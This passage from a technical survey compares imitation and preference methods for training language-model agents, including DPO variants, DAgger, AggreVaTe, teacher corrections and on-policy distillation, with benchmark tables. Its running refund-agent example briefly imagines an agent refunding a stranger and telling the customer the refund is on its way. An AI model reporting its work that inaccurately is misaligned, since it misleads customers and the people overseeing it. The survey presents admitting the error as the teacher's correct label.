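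With filtered failures and Llama 2, DMPO scored 72.4 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, against 68.5 for ETO, and was within a point of ETO on WebShop and the new ScienceWorld tasks. But these ETO scores come from a rerun by Shi and colleagues. ETO's original ScienceWorld scores were higher than DMPO's, at 73.8 against 72.4 on familiar tasks and 65.0 against 61.7 on new ones.

Peng and colleagues applied DMPO to a 4-billion-parameter terminal agent after SFT. They had the agent attempt each of 602 automatically generated environments twice, and kept the two attempts as a preference pair whenever one passed more tests than the other. The table shows the percentage of benchmark tasks solved.

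| Training | Terminal-Bench 1.0 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminal-Bench Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.69 | 4.78 | 21.50 | 13.66 |
| SFT, then DMPO | 14.38 | 6.10 | 23.00 | 14.49 |

The gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is smaller than the 1.8-point variation between runs of the SFT model. Peng and colleagues didn't try plain DPO, so the experiment doesn't show whether the weights on the steps mattered.

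### Agentic-DPO: one wrong step at each teacher state

A method can avoid the problem of blaming a whole run by comparing single steps from the same state. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, get such pairs from ordinary teacher recordings without running any tools:

1. SFT trains the student on the recordings. A frozen copy becomes the reference model.
2. At each teacher state in a batch, the current student writes four possible next steps.
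3. Software discards steps that it can't parse and steps equivalent to the teacher's, meaning the same tool with the same arguments. Of those left, the one the student considers most likely becomes the rejected step, and the teacher's step is the chosen one. If none is left, this state produces no pair.
4. Training minimises the DPO loss on these pairs plus 0.5 times the SFT loss on the teacher's steps.
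5. The updated student writes new steps, for five rounds in all.

The loss divides $\beta$ by the square root of the longer step's token count, so that long messages don't dominate short tool calls.

For the refund agent, the state might be the customer's first message, with the correct search as the chosen step and the misspelled search as the rejected one. This pair trains the agent at the step where the mistake happens. The next table gives success rates in percent on the retail part of τ-Bench, averaged over three training runs. DFT is a reweighted form of SFT.

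| Training | 2B model | 4B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18.0 | 20.4 | 21.7 |
| SFT with rewritten recordings | 22.1 | 26.5 | 23.8 |
| DFT | 25.4 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| ETO | 28.5 | 32.6 | 20.9 |
| GRPO (online reinforcement learning) | 32.1 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
| Agentic-DPO | 35.2 | 38.5 | 41.4 |

For the 9B model, Agentic-DPO and GRPO are effectively tied, given their standard deviations of 3.5 and 2.5 points. But an Agentic-DPO update took 1.6 times as long as an SFT update, while a GRPO update, which needs fresh multi-turn rollouts, took 13.6 times as long. ETO's result of 20.9 has a standard deviation of 11.8, so it is a poor estimate of what ETO can do with this model. DFT closes more than half of the gap between SFT and Agentic-DPO without using any rejected steps, which suggests that plain SFT was a weak baseline here.

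Agentic-DPO also includes the rewritten recordings in the second row. Chen and Yuille present each recorded decision in several forms, with different call formats and tool names, and always give both steps in a pair the same form. Otherwise the model could lower the DPO loss by learning to prefer a format. In some histories, they also insert a wrong but valid tool call and an error message just before the teacher's step, and begin that step with a remark that the last call failed.

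Tests on StableToolBench, a benchmark of calls to many different software services, measured how much each part contributed. The altered version changes tool names, descriptions and other details without changing which decision is right. Accuracy is in percent.

| Version | Qwen3.5-2B, original | Qwen3.5-2B, altered | Gemma 3 4B, original | Gemma 3 4B, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Agentic-DPO | 90.9 | 85.5 | 76.5 | 72.8 |
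| Without SFT first | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Without the SFT loss during DPO | 72.5 | 68.2 | 62.5 | 58.1 |
| Without new formats and names | 88.5 | 75.3 | 75.8 | 61.2 |
| Without inserted mistakes | 89.2 | 78.5 | 76.1 | 65.3 |
| Without either kind of rewriting | 88.0 | 76.6 | 74.4 | 64.0 |
| SFT with rewritten recordings, no DPO | 83.4 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 70.1 |
| SFT only | 57.1 | 52.3 | 65.4 | 50.1 |

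Without SFT first, DPO made the models' output drift out of the required format until the software could parse none of it. The untrained Qwen model scored 45.2 percent on the original version, so training made it much worse. As with ETO, DPO needed a student that could already imitate the teacher.

When the SFT loss was removed from the DPO stage, both models scored about ten points lower on the original tasks than they did after SFT on rewritten recordings alone, so the DPO stage undid part of what they had learned. Likelihood displacement, in which the chosen step loses probability along with the rejected one, would explain this. Chen and Yuille give preventing it as one reason for including the SFT loss.

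The SFT loss also accounts for most of the update at the start of the DPO stage. With $\beta = 0.008$, the paper's simplified analysis gives the SFT loss a weight of 0.5 in the first update and the DPO loss a weight of 0.004. The DPO loss may matter more later, because the SFT weight falls as the student learns the teacher's step, while such a small $\beta$ keeps the DPO weight nearly constant. The ablations don't include a version that continues with the SFT loss alone, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from the rejected steps and how much from further SFT.

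Rewriting made little difference on the original tasks but greatly improved results on the altered ones. DPO without rewriting did worse on altered tools than SFT with rewriting. The improvement also extended to kinds of change that the student never saw in training. Qwen3.5-2B scored 89.6 percent on the two kinds of change that resemble the rewriting and 86.9 percent on the other seven. Its lowest score was 84.5 percent, when unrelated tools were added to the list. The advantage of DPO with rewriting over SFT with rewriting is less certain, because Chen and Yuille report two different scores for the SFT baseline on the altered tasks, 81.1 percent in the main results and about 61 percent in the breakdown by type of change.

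In a separate test, the 9B model was trained on one public collection of tool calls and evaluated on BFCL, an unrelated benchmark. On the part of BFCL that uses real users' requests, SFT lowered accuracy from 56.1 to 51.5 percent, while Agentic-DPO raised it to 57.2 percent.

Agentic-DPO's rejected steps are on-policy, but every state comes from a teacher trajectory, an important limit that Chen and Yuille acknowledge. In terms of the classical bound, the method lowers $\epsilon$, the mistake rate on the teacher's states. This makes a first mistake less likely but gives the student no direct training in what to do after one. The student proposes the misspelled search, but no tool runs, so it never receives the empty list the search would return.

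The inserted mistakes only partly substitute for the student's own, because they are scripted and the preferred next step is always the one the teacher took without the mistake. That step is appropriate after a failed lookup, but an agent that has already refunded the wrong customer should not carry on as planned.

A step can also be rejected just for differing from the teacher's. If the customer's message contains both an email address and an order number, searching by either is fine, but the software would treat the student's order-number search as wrong because the teacher used the email address.

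### Pairs from the point where two runs diverge

Tang found single steps to compare in another way, taking both steps in each pair from the agent's own runs. For each customer-service task that the agent had sometimes solved and sometimes failed, software looked for the turn where a successful run and a failed run diverged. It first searched for a matching situation in the two runs, with the same customer or order, the same kind of pending goal and at least 40 percent overlap in the known facts. If it found none, it compared the runs message by message from the start. The successful run's history up to that turn became the prompt, with its next step as the chosen response and the failed run's step as the rejected one.

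A filter then used the benchmark's labels of correct actions to drop any pair where the successful run had already made a mistake or the rejected step was correct. In retail this removed 57 percent of the candidates, so the point where two runs diverge is often not where one of them goes wrong. Only 161 pairs remained in total.

The next table gives average rewards on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-Bench. ToolGraph combines the planning guide in Tang's deployment prompt with rules for choosing among candidate tool calls, without changing the model's weights.

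| Version | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Banking | All 375 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 9B agent | 0.600 | 0.219 | 0.465–0.480 | 0.062 | 0.304 |
| With ToolGraph | 0.667 | 0.289 | 0.465–0.480 | 0.058 | 0.338 |
| With ToolGraph and DPO | 0.713 | 0.319 | 0.465–0.480 | 0.072 | 0.355 |

For telecom, Tang gives only the range across the three versions. Two-thirds of the improvement came from ToolGraph. DPO contributed only 0.017, part of which could come from Tang's choice of settings on the test tasks. The original agent's score comes from a single run.

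This kind of pair is of little use in telecom. In about half of the telecom runs, the agent spent all 50 steps looking up one phone line after another and never took an action. Tang suggests that demonstrations of when to stop gathering information would suit this problem better.

Tang also found a useful warning sign: a drop in the probability the model gives the chosen steps, relative to the reference model. The deployed model gave these steps slightly more probability than the reference model did, with an average log-ratio of +0.03. A more aggressive setting separated chosen from rejected steps much more widely and ranked 94 percent of pairs correctly, but the chosen steps' log-ratio fell to −1.16, and the agent lost much of its ability on airline and retail tasks. Developers who monitored only the margin between chosen and rejected steps would have picked this model.

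### Whole trajectories or single steps

The methods differ in who produced each part of a pair. In the table, "student" means the student at the time of data collection.

| Method | Chosen step | State before it | Rejected step | State before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Usually teacher | Usually teacher | Usually student | Usually student |
| Xiong and colleagues; DMPO run by Peng and colleagues | Student | Student | Student | Student |
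| Agentic-DPO | Teacher | Teacher | Student | Teacher |
| Divergence points | Student | Student | Student | Student, from the successful run |

DPO on whole trajectories doesn't separate good steps from bad ones. If one of twenty steps in the rejected trajectory was wrong, DPO still lowers the probability of the other nineteen. When the student wrote both trajectories, much of this effect cancels out over many pairs, because a sensible step appears in chosen trajectories about as often as in rejected ones. It doesn't cancel out in ETO, because the chosen trajectory is the teacher's and the rejected one is the student's, so sensible steps are worded differently in the two.

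Reinforcement learning from outcomes has a similar weakness. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every attempt either passes or fails, a basic form of GRPO averages over all pairs of a successful and a failed attempt. Each pair pushes the model in the same direction as in trajectory-level DPO, and only the weights on the pairs differ. The comparison assumes that the current student wrote both attempts, so it doesn't apply to ETO.

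Single-step pairs are more precise, but they require a way to identify the bad step. Agentic-DPO assumes that the teacher is right, and Tang relied on labels that most real tasks lack. Truong and colleagues matched each state in a successful run to the most similar state in a failed one and compared the steps taken from each. Adding these comparisons to trajectory-level DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter agent's accuracy from 61.6 to 76.0 percent on Bamboogle, a set of multi-step factual questions, and from 21.3 to 36.2 percent on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. The matched states aren't identical, and a good step from the failed run can still be rejected. Even so, the large gains suggest that rough credit assignment helps.

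Training on a wrong guess about which step was at fault can do more harm than comparing whole trajectories. Song and colleagues tried a step-level version of ETO on WebShop that started from teacher states, as Agentic-DPO does, but used the final reward to judge the student's next step. The score fell from 63.1 after SFT to 8.3. A lower learning rate and a larger $\beta$ brought it back to 62.8, but ETO with whole trajectories scored 67.4. They suspect that the final reward was too inaccurate for judging a single step. Agentic-DPO's added SFT loss may also have protected it from a similar drop.

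The evidence on variance is also mixed. In principle, comparing whole trajectories is noisier because it sums log-ratios from many steps, most of which did not affect the outcome. Chen and Yuille attribute ETO's 11.8-point spread on τ-Bench to this noise. But ETO's spread was only about two points for their two smaller models, and GRPO, which also scores whole attempts, varied by 2.5 points with the 9B model, so something more specific probably went wrong in the experiment with the 11.8-point spread.

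Whole trajectories cover more states, since they include what happened after the student's mistakes. Pairs made entirely from the student's own runs can teach recovery if the student recovers in some of them. But if the refund student invents an order number every time it gets an empty list, its runs contain no better step to prefer, however the developer pairs them.

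## Teacher corrections that start from the agent's own states

If neither the student's own runs nor the teacher's recorded trajectories show what to do after an empty search result, a developer can give the teacher the student's history and have it generate the next action.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works in rounds:

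1. Train a first student on the teacher's recordings.
2. Let the student attempt some tasks, and save every state it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher what step it would take in each of those states. The teacher's answer is only a label, and the environment carries out the student's own step.
4. Add the new pairs of states and teacher steps to all the earlier data, and train the student again on everything.
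5. Go back to step 2 with the new student. After the last round, keep whichever student did best on validation tasks.

According to *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018), the main advantage is that the teacher shows the student how to recover from its mistakes.

The teacher can also take some of the steps. In round $i$, the teacher acts with probability $\beta_i$ and the student acts otherwise, which stops a weak early student from ruining every run. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) states that the average of $\beta_i$ over the rounds must shrink to zero, so the student must eventually take nearly all the steps.

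Suppose the refund student handles 1,000 conversations in its first round. It misspells the address in about 20 of them, and one of those might go like this:

| State | Student's step | Teacher's label |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a refund | Searches with a misspelled address | Search with the correct address |
| The search returned an empty list | Refunds an invented order number | Search again with the correct address |
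| The money went to a stranger | Says that the refund is on its way | Admit the error and hand the case to a person |

After this round, the training data contain about 20 examples of what to do with an empty list. The retrained student will make mistakes in other states, and the next round collects labels there. Each round therefore collects many corrections for the mistakes the student makes often and none for those it has stopped making.

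This is how DAgger tries to lower $\epsilon'$, the mistake rate on the student's own states that appears in the linear bound. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the mistake rate of a policy $\pi$ on the states from round $i$, and let $\pi_i$ be the student that reached them. Theorists call a training method no-regret if

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi) + \gamma_N$$

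where $\gamma_N$ goes to zero as the number of rounds $N$ grows. The left side is the students' average mistake rate on their own states, so at least one of the students does no worse than the right side. The minimum on the right is the mistake rate of the best single policy for all the states collected.

Either term on the right can be large for a language model. If the student is too small to copy its teacher, even the best single policy makes many mistakes. The usual proofs that $\gamma_N$ vanishes assume a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Ross and colleagues say that their result needs further assumptions.

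Retraining the student on all the accumulated data is optional. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* points out that the guarantee also covers methods that update the student on each new dataset in turn, as gradient descent does, provided they are no-regret.

### AggreVaTe and the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats every departure from the teacher as an equal mistake, so searching by order number when the teacher would have used the email address counts as much as refunding the wrong person. AggreVaTe, which Ross and Bagnell introduced in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014), weighs actions by their consequences. The student acts until a randomly chosen step, the algorithm tries an action there, and the teacher finishes the task. The total cost from that point on is the action's cost-to-go, and the student learns to choose actions with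 a low cost-to-go.

The cost-to-go is small when the agent misspells a search, because the teacher needs only one more search. If the agent refunds a stranger, the teacher can't get the money back and the whole task is lost, so the cost-to-go is much higher.

Each run measures the cost of only one action, so collecting data is expensive when the teacher is a large language model. Recent methods for language-model agents switch from student to teacher as AggreVaTe does, but they train on the teacher's steps as ordinary SFT data and don't use the measured costs.

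### Letting the teacher finish the run

In basic DAgger, the environment never carries out the teacher's answers, so unit tests can't show whether they were any good. Lauffer and colleagues wanted to keep such tests, since filtering by them has mattered a great deal in training coding agents. They call their method on-policy expert corrections:

1. Software draws a random turn number between 0 and 30, and the student works on a bug until that turn.
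2. The teacher takes over and works until the end. The software first rewrites the history in the teacher's prompt and tool-call format, but doesn't tell the teacher that another model wrote it.
3. The software keeps the run only if the final patch passes every unit test. It also drops runs with long stretches of repeated actions or file reading.
4. SFT trains the student on the teacher's turns, with the student's own turns masked out of the loss.

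If the student submits a patch before the teacher's turn comes, the run has no teacher steps and the software discards it.

The larger student was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model that had already trained on 2,000 trajectories from its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows the percentage of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems the student solved after further training.

| Further training data | Solved |
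|---|---|
| None | 31.2 |
| 3,000 teacher trajectories | 36.0 |
| 961 corrections and 961 teacher trajectories | 39.0 |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 teacher trajectories | 40.0 |
| Corrections, with the student's turns in the loss | 31.8 |
| Corrections, with the repetitive runs left in | 36.4 |

Replacing about a third of the 3,000 teacher trajectories with corrections led to 20 more solved problems out of 500, a gain of four percentage points. If the two models had been tested on independent samples of 500 problems, the 95 percent margin of error on that gain would be about six points either way. Both models attempted the same problems, which should narrow the margin, though perhaps not enough to rule out chance.

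Another comparison supports the same conclusion. SWE-smith-LM-32B, also built on Qwen2.5-Coder, was trained on 5,016 Claude trajectories, about the same total as the best corrected student. It solved 36.4 percent of tasks when Lauffer and colleagues tested it, but its developers had reported 40.2 percent, so a change of evaluation setup can shift a score by as much as the corrections did.

The effect of masking is much clearer. When the student's turns counted in the loss, nearly all the gain disappeared. Those turns include the mistakes that the teacher then repaired, so the student was trained on the mistakes as well as the repairs. Training the 32B student only on its own successful runs also made it considerably worse. Masking made no difference to a 7B student, which went from 13.3 to 17 percent on SWE-bench Lite with or without it.

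In the 32B experiments, the repetition filter removed only 45 runs, but the student solved 18 fewer problems when they were left in. Without the filter, the 7B student fell to 11 percent, below its starting point. Its teacher was prone to loops, so the student was probably learning to loop. This explanation is less convincing with Claude as the teacher. The mask already kept the student's own loops out of the loss, and part of the 18-problem drop could be noise.

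#### Mixtures and the moment of takeover

In early experiments, training on a mixture of corrections and full teacher trajectories worked better than training on either alone. This may be because full trajectories supply teacher labels for the first turns of a task. The corrections contain few of these labels, since the sampling scheme has the teacher make the opening move in only about one draw in 31.

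Lauffer and colleagues also tested when the teacher should take over. They trained three students, each on 372 corrections from one range of takeover turns plus 372 teacher trajectories. The students solved 31.0 percent of problems with takeovers at turns 0 to 6, 32.4 percent at turns 7 to 15 and 32.6 percent at turns 16 to 30. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that later takeovers help more, but the test doesn't settle this. The highest and lowest scores differ by only eight problems out of 500, and all three are close to the 31.2 percent scored by the student they started from.

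#### Teachers that can't rescue the run

On the 2,308 tasks in the main training set, 62.3 percent of the mixed runs passed the tests, even though a model had solved each task before. On 2,476 other, harder tasks, 12 percent passed. A failed run can take as much teacher time as a successful one and adds nothing to the training data.

The filter also leaves the student with examples of recovery only from mistakes that its teacher could repair. Once the refund student has paid a stranger, no continuation can pass a check that the right customer got the money, so the filter discards them all. The best step at that point is to report the mistake, and the student gets no example of doing so, although plain DAgger would keep the teacher's label for that step.

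Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives up DAgger's no-regret guarantee. After the teacher takes over, each of its steps adds an action to the history that the student might not have taken, so later states result only partly from the student's own behaviour. The corrections also become outdated as training changes the student, because they start from histories that an earlier version produced. Lauffer and colleagues suggest collecting corrections in several rounds, but they ran only one.

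### Alternating turns between student and teacher

Li and colleagues stay closer to the original DAgger algorithm. At every turn, software selects either the student or the teacher to act. The teacher labels the state whoever acts, and the student is trained on those labels with SFT. They collect five rounds of 512 runs each, drop runs that end without a valid patch, and update the student on each new batch instead of retraining on all the data collected so far.

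The teacher acts on every turn in the first round, on 80 percent of turns in the second and on 60 percent from the third round on. Because its share never falls below 60 percent, the average of $\beta_i$ can't shrink to zero, so DAgger's guarantee doesn't cover this schedule. The schedule also limits which states the student practises on. When the teacher takes 60 percent of turns, the chance that the student takes three given turns in a row is only 6.4 percent. The data therefore contain many states just after a single student mistake and few after a long chain of them.

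In their AggreVaTe-style scheme, the student acts alone for a random number of turns, up to 40, and the teacher then finishes the run. This resembles on-policy expert corrections, except that the teacher also labels the student's part of the run, which Lauffer and colleagues mask.

Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 students on 2,338 programming tasks from SWE-Gym, with a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher. The next table shows the percentage of problems solved on 100 SWE-Gym tasks held out from training and on the 466 SWE-bench Verified problems that ran in their software.

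| Training | 4B, SWE-Gym | 4B, Verified | 8B, SWE-Gym | 8B, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 8.0 | 11.6 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| SFT | 15.0 | 22.9 | 12.0 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 16.0 | 23.4 | 16.0 | 26.2 |
| AggreVaTe-style | 16.0 | 24.5 | 17.0 | 27.3 |
| DAgger-style | 17.0 | 27.3 | 19.0 | 29.8 |

The DAgger-style scheme scored highest in every column. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved about 20 more problems than SFT with the 4B student and about 30 more with the 8B student. Only the 8B lead is clearly larger than chance could produce in samples of this size. Its lead over on-policy distillation is 17 or 18 problems. The agreement between the two student sizes is somewhat reassuring, although both were tested on the same problems.

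The baselines weren't equally strong. The reinforcement-learning students trained on only 293 tasks and hardly improved. The SFT students had 684 teacher runs that had all passed the tests, while the DAgger-style students had up to 2,560 runs with labels throughout. Li and colleagues also compared the methods at matched numbers of training samples, using the 4B student and 100 of the Verified problems. At the largest budget, the student solved 26 problems after DAgger-style training and 19 after SFT. At about 3,000 samples, it solved 20 with either mixed scheme and 13 with on-policy distillation.

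Li and colleagues attribute that early lead to a cold-start problem. A weak student acting alone soon reaches states where nothing useful can happen. A teacher can get it out by taking some of the turns, but not by only scoring the student's tokens. This explanation fits the numbers, but it also means that part of the scheme's advantage comes from states the student did not reach by itself.

The DAgger-style scheme beat the AggreVaTe-style one by 12 or 13 Verified problems at both sizes, but each gap is small enough to be noise. Among the 4B students' submitted patches that failed, 16 percent edited the wrong file after AggreVaTe-style training, compared with 20 percent after DAgger-style training. Li and colleagues think longer stretches of teacher demonstration may help a student learn to find the right file.

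Asking the teacher at every turn of a mixed run takes about as many teacher calls as recording the teacher working alone for a run of the same length, because both need one call per turn. The extra expense comes from keeping the teacher available through every round.

### How long the teacher should continue

A teacher's correction can last one step, as in DAgger, continue to the end of the task, or stop anywhere in between. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) compares these options by how much teacher output each requires, including output that a filter later discards. Earlier comparisons between corrections and full demonstrations left out the discarded output. The paper also describes several DAgger variants from robotics, where the teacher is often a person, that limit how much of the teacher's time is needed. One lets the person decide when to step in, and others learn a rule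 for when to call on the person.

At typical token prices, having the teacher continue for a few steps from one student history costs less per step than taking single steps from several histories. Commercial providers typically charge four or five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens, and about a tenth of the input price for text the model has just read. For example, the student's history might be 10,000 tokens long, with 200 tokens per teacher step and 300 per tool result. At an input price of 1 per token and an output price of 5, the first teacher step costs 11,000, of which 10,000 is for reading the history. The next two cost about 2,500 each because the history is now charged at the lower rate. Three steps from one history come to about 16,000, while single steps from three different histories would cost 33,000.

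In the study, the student first finishes a whole run. Software then picks a random turn from that run and restores the environment to that point, and the teacher continues for a limited number of steps. The outcome is not checked. Training then restarts from the base model on the original demonstrations plus the corrections, with the loss computed only on the teacher's steps.

The 3-billion-parameter student was tested on HotpotQA, whose questions need several searches and allow at most five turns each. The 8-billion-parameter student was tested on OpenThoughts-TB-Dev, a set of 70 command-line tasks, and the 0.5-billion-parameter student on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks with up to 50 steps. The table gives the gain in percentage points from the shortest corrections that met the study's criteria, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. The last column compares the teacher's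 total cost for these corrections with its total cost for the best-scoring set of full demonstrations.

| Benchmark | Teacher steps | Gain over the starting student | Gain over the best demonstrations | Cost saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2 | 1.55 (1.19 to 1.91) | 0.50 (0.14 to 0.86) | 20.4% |
| OpenThoughts-TB-Dev | 3 | 7.65 (1.77 to 13.65) | 5.43 (0.43 to 10.41) | 82.7% |
| ALFWorld | To the end | 3.96 (1.45 to 6.53) | 1.12 (−1.49 to 3.82) | 4.9% |

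The 83 percent saving is relative to training on about 11,400 full demonstrations, most of which had barely improved the student. It scored 11.4 percent with 1,520 demonstrations, 13.6 percent with 11,400 and 13.2 percent with all 15,209. Adding reinforcement learning after all 15,209 raised the score to only 16.7 percent. With 760 demonstrations and 760 three-step corrections, the student scored 19.1 percent, though the cost also includes the other 760 demonstrations needed to train the starting student. The corrections therefore helped in a way that more demonstrations did not, but with 70 test tasks the size of the gain is very uncertain.

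On HotpotQA, the gain over demonstrations is half a point. The interval around this gain is narrow because the test has 7,405 questions, but it accounts only for variation in the choice of test questions, not for variation between training runs. On the development questions, changing only the number of training epochs moved the best score from the same data by up to 2.6 points.

The ALFWorld result is the weakest. Full continuations did not clearly improve on additional demonstrations and saved little. Stopping after five steps cut the teacher's output by 22 percent compared with full continuations, but it also lowered the average score by 1.77 points, to slightly below that of the best demonstrations.

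#### One step, a few or all of them

A few teacher steps were usually better than one. On the command-line tasks, three steps beat one by 7.76 points (0.55 to 15.00), and the teacher's total cost rose by only 11 percent. On HotpotQA, two steps beat one by 0.41 points. Letting the teacher continue to the end of the task brought no measurable further gain on either benchmark. But on ALFWorld, full continuations beat three steps by 3.82 points (0.75 to 7.00).

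These results fit a trade-off in how long the teacher's continuation should be. One step may be too short to show a recovery. After the empty list, for example, the refund agent has to search again and then check that it has found the right order. Long continuations use the budget on states that result from the teacher's actions and that the student will rarely reach. The best length depends on the task, and the study gives no rule for choosing it without trying several.

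The study also tested whether to discard continuations in which the teacher fails after taking over. With full continuations, keeping only the successful ones changed accuracy by −0.25 points on HotpotQA and +1.21 on ALFWorld, and neither change was clear. A teacher that fails the task may still take sensible steps along the way. Filtering shortens training but doesn't reduce how much the teacher must generate, since each continuation has to be finished before it can be judged.

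Calling the teacher only for runs that the student had failed, combined with the success filter, reduced the cost by 30 percent on HotpotQA and 42 percent on ALFWorld. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell by 0.48 points, but training on only the first three teacher steps of each continuation recovered most of the loss. The study suggests that continuations are often long because the teacher is struggling, so their last steps are poor examples.

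The way the software draws the takeover turn also affects the data. Lauffer and colleagues drew it from a fixed range and discarded the run if the student had already finished by that turn, so long runs were kept more often. If half of the student's runs last 2 turns and half last 30, a draw between 1 and 30 places about 94 percent of the takeovers in the long runs. Drawing from each run's actual length gives both kinds the same number of takeovers. Lauffer and colleagues argue for equal numbers but didn't test whether they lead to a better student.

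#### Against distillation and reinforcement learning

A separate ALFWorld experiment compared three-step corrections with on-policy distillation. The 0.6-billion-parameter student initially solved 69.8 percent of tasks in familiar rooms and 71.5 percent in new ones. Corrections raised these rates to 82.7 and 77.2 percent using 0.67 GPU-hours. Distillation reached at best 73.0 and 72.9 percent after 9.9 GPU-hours.

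The difference in hours exaggerates the difference in computation, because GPUs sat idle during distillation until new runs were ready. Distillation used about twice as many arithmetic operations as the corrections. The corrected student also trained on 64 extra demonstrations. The comparison accounts for the resources they used, but doesn't show how much of the gain they produced. Each method ran only once, so better settings might also have helped distillation.

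On HotpotQA, single-step corrections brought a student to 50.4 percent accuracy using the equivalent of 0.37 hours on an eight-GPU machine, including the teacher's fee converted into rental time. Two reinforcement-learning methods that started from the same student took 1.67 and 2.09 hours to pass that score. These results don't show which method would reach higher accuracy with a larger budget.

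All of these corrections came from a single round with one fixed student, so the problem of stale histories applies here as much as it does to on-policy expert corrections. Neither study measured how quickly corrections lose their value.

### Correcting only the first mistake

The teacher can be more selective still. In SCoRe, the method proposed in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, it reads the student's whole run before it corrects anything:

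1. Behaviour cloning on a fifth of the training tasks teaches the student the basic loop of reasoning and tool use.
2. The student attempts a new task alone. If its answer is wrong, the teacher finds the earliest wrong step and replaces only that one.
3. The student continues from the corrected step. If it fails again, the teacher corrects the next mistake, up to five attempts in all.
4. If the student then solves the task, its success suggests that the correction was right, and the run goes into the training data.

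The paper gives two reasons for preferring this to DAgger. Many steps can be judged only later, when a tool result comes back or the task fails, so a teacher that labels each state as it comes up lacks the evidence to label it correctly. DAgger also trains on every label, whereas SCoRe drops corrections that don't lead the student to a solution.

Most tasks that needed help needed only one correction. In those cases, the teacher read and wrote about 800 tokens for a mathematics problem and 1,260 for a search question. The student then trains on the corrected runs with SFT before moving to reinforcement learning, which starts just before its original mistake. It gets the full reward for solving the task. If it fails, it gets 0.5 for reproducing the teacher's correction, or 0.1 for a well-formed step that differs from its original mistake.

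The table gives average scores in percent. The eight reasoning benchmarks cover mathematics and factual questions, and the four search benchmarks need longer chains of tool calls. ARPO is another reinforcement learning method. The teacher is a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Training | 7B student, reasoning | 8B student, search |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 43.0 | 22.8 |
| SCoRe, SFT only | 46.1 | 25.4 |
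| Behaviour cloning, then GRPO | 48.2 | 22.2 |
| Behaviour cloning, then ARPO | 49.2 | 25.8 |
| SCoRe, SFT and reinforcement learning | 52.3 | 30.5 |
| Teacher, without training | 51.1 | 27.3 |

With the same total number of training tasks, corrections improved scores by about three points over behaviour cloning, and reinforcement learning added a larger gain. The 7B student's final average was 52.3 when its reinforcement learning runs began just before the mistake, but 48.4 when they began at the start of each task. The averages are more reliable than the individual scores because some of the benchmarks are small, with only 30 problems in each of the two AIME sets.

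SCoRe trains on the student's own steps as well as the teacher's. Doing the same eliminated the gain for the 32B student in Lauffer and colleagues' experiments. The difference is probably that SCoRe has already replaced the steps the teacher found to be wrong, while an on-policy expert correction still contains the student's mistakes.

The paper's linear bound for SCoRe assumes that the student rarely departs from its teacher in the states the student itself reaches. If each wrong step counts as 1, the bound follows almost by definition, because it is only the sum of the mistakes at each step. The hard part is making the assumption true. According to the paper, the result is conditional, and the method reduces compounding error without eliminating it.

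SCoRe leaves tasks that the student can't finish after five attempts out of the SFT data, just as Lauffer and colleagues left out unrescued runs. It keeps some of them for reinforcement learning, where the student can look for its own solution. On 200 such tasks that it had never trained on, the student solved 17 percent of the mathematics problems and 20 percent of the search questions after SFT. Reinforcement learning raised these rates to 24 and 26 percent.

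For the refund agent, the teacher would trace the failure back to the misspelled search and replace it with a correct one. The student then finds the order and refunds it. This shows how to avoid the mistake, but the run no longer contains the empty list, so the student still gets no practice with it. If the teacher had taken over one turn later, the empty list would have stayed in the history and the teacher would have shown how to recover from it. According to *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, PivotOPD (He and co-authors, 2026) has the teacher pick out the decisive mistakes and trains the student on the corrected step together with a few turns of recovery.

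## Teacher scoring of the agent's own output

A teacher can also train a student without writing any steps. In on-policy distillation, the student does the whole task, and the teacher only computes the probability it would have given each of the student's tokens. This gives feedback on every token instead of a single pass or fail at the end. But the student has to propose every step itself, and on long tasks it can reach histories where the teacher's probabilities are a poor guide.

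### How a token gets its score

Thinking Machines built the method on ordinary reinforcement-learning software:

1. The student attempts a task, and the software saves the probability the student gave each token it wrote.
2. The teacher reads the attempt in a single pass and returns its own probability for each of those tokens, given the same text before it.
3. The software turns the two probabilities into a score for each token.
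4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely, in proportion to the score.
5. The updated student makes new attempts.

The score for token $j$ of step $t$ is

$$A_{t,j} = \log \frac{\pi_T(a_{t,j} \mid s_t, a_{t,<j})}{\pi_\theta(a_{t,j} \mid s_t, a_{t,<j})}$$

The average of this score over everything the student might write at that point is the negative reverse KL, so a higher average means the student is closer to the teacher. Tool results are masked, as in SFT.

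Suppose the refund student is copying an email address and has reached the letter that it drops once in fifty requests.

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct letter | 0.98 | 0.9999 | +0.02 |
| The letter after it | 0.02 | 0.0001 | −5.30 |

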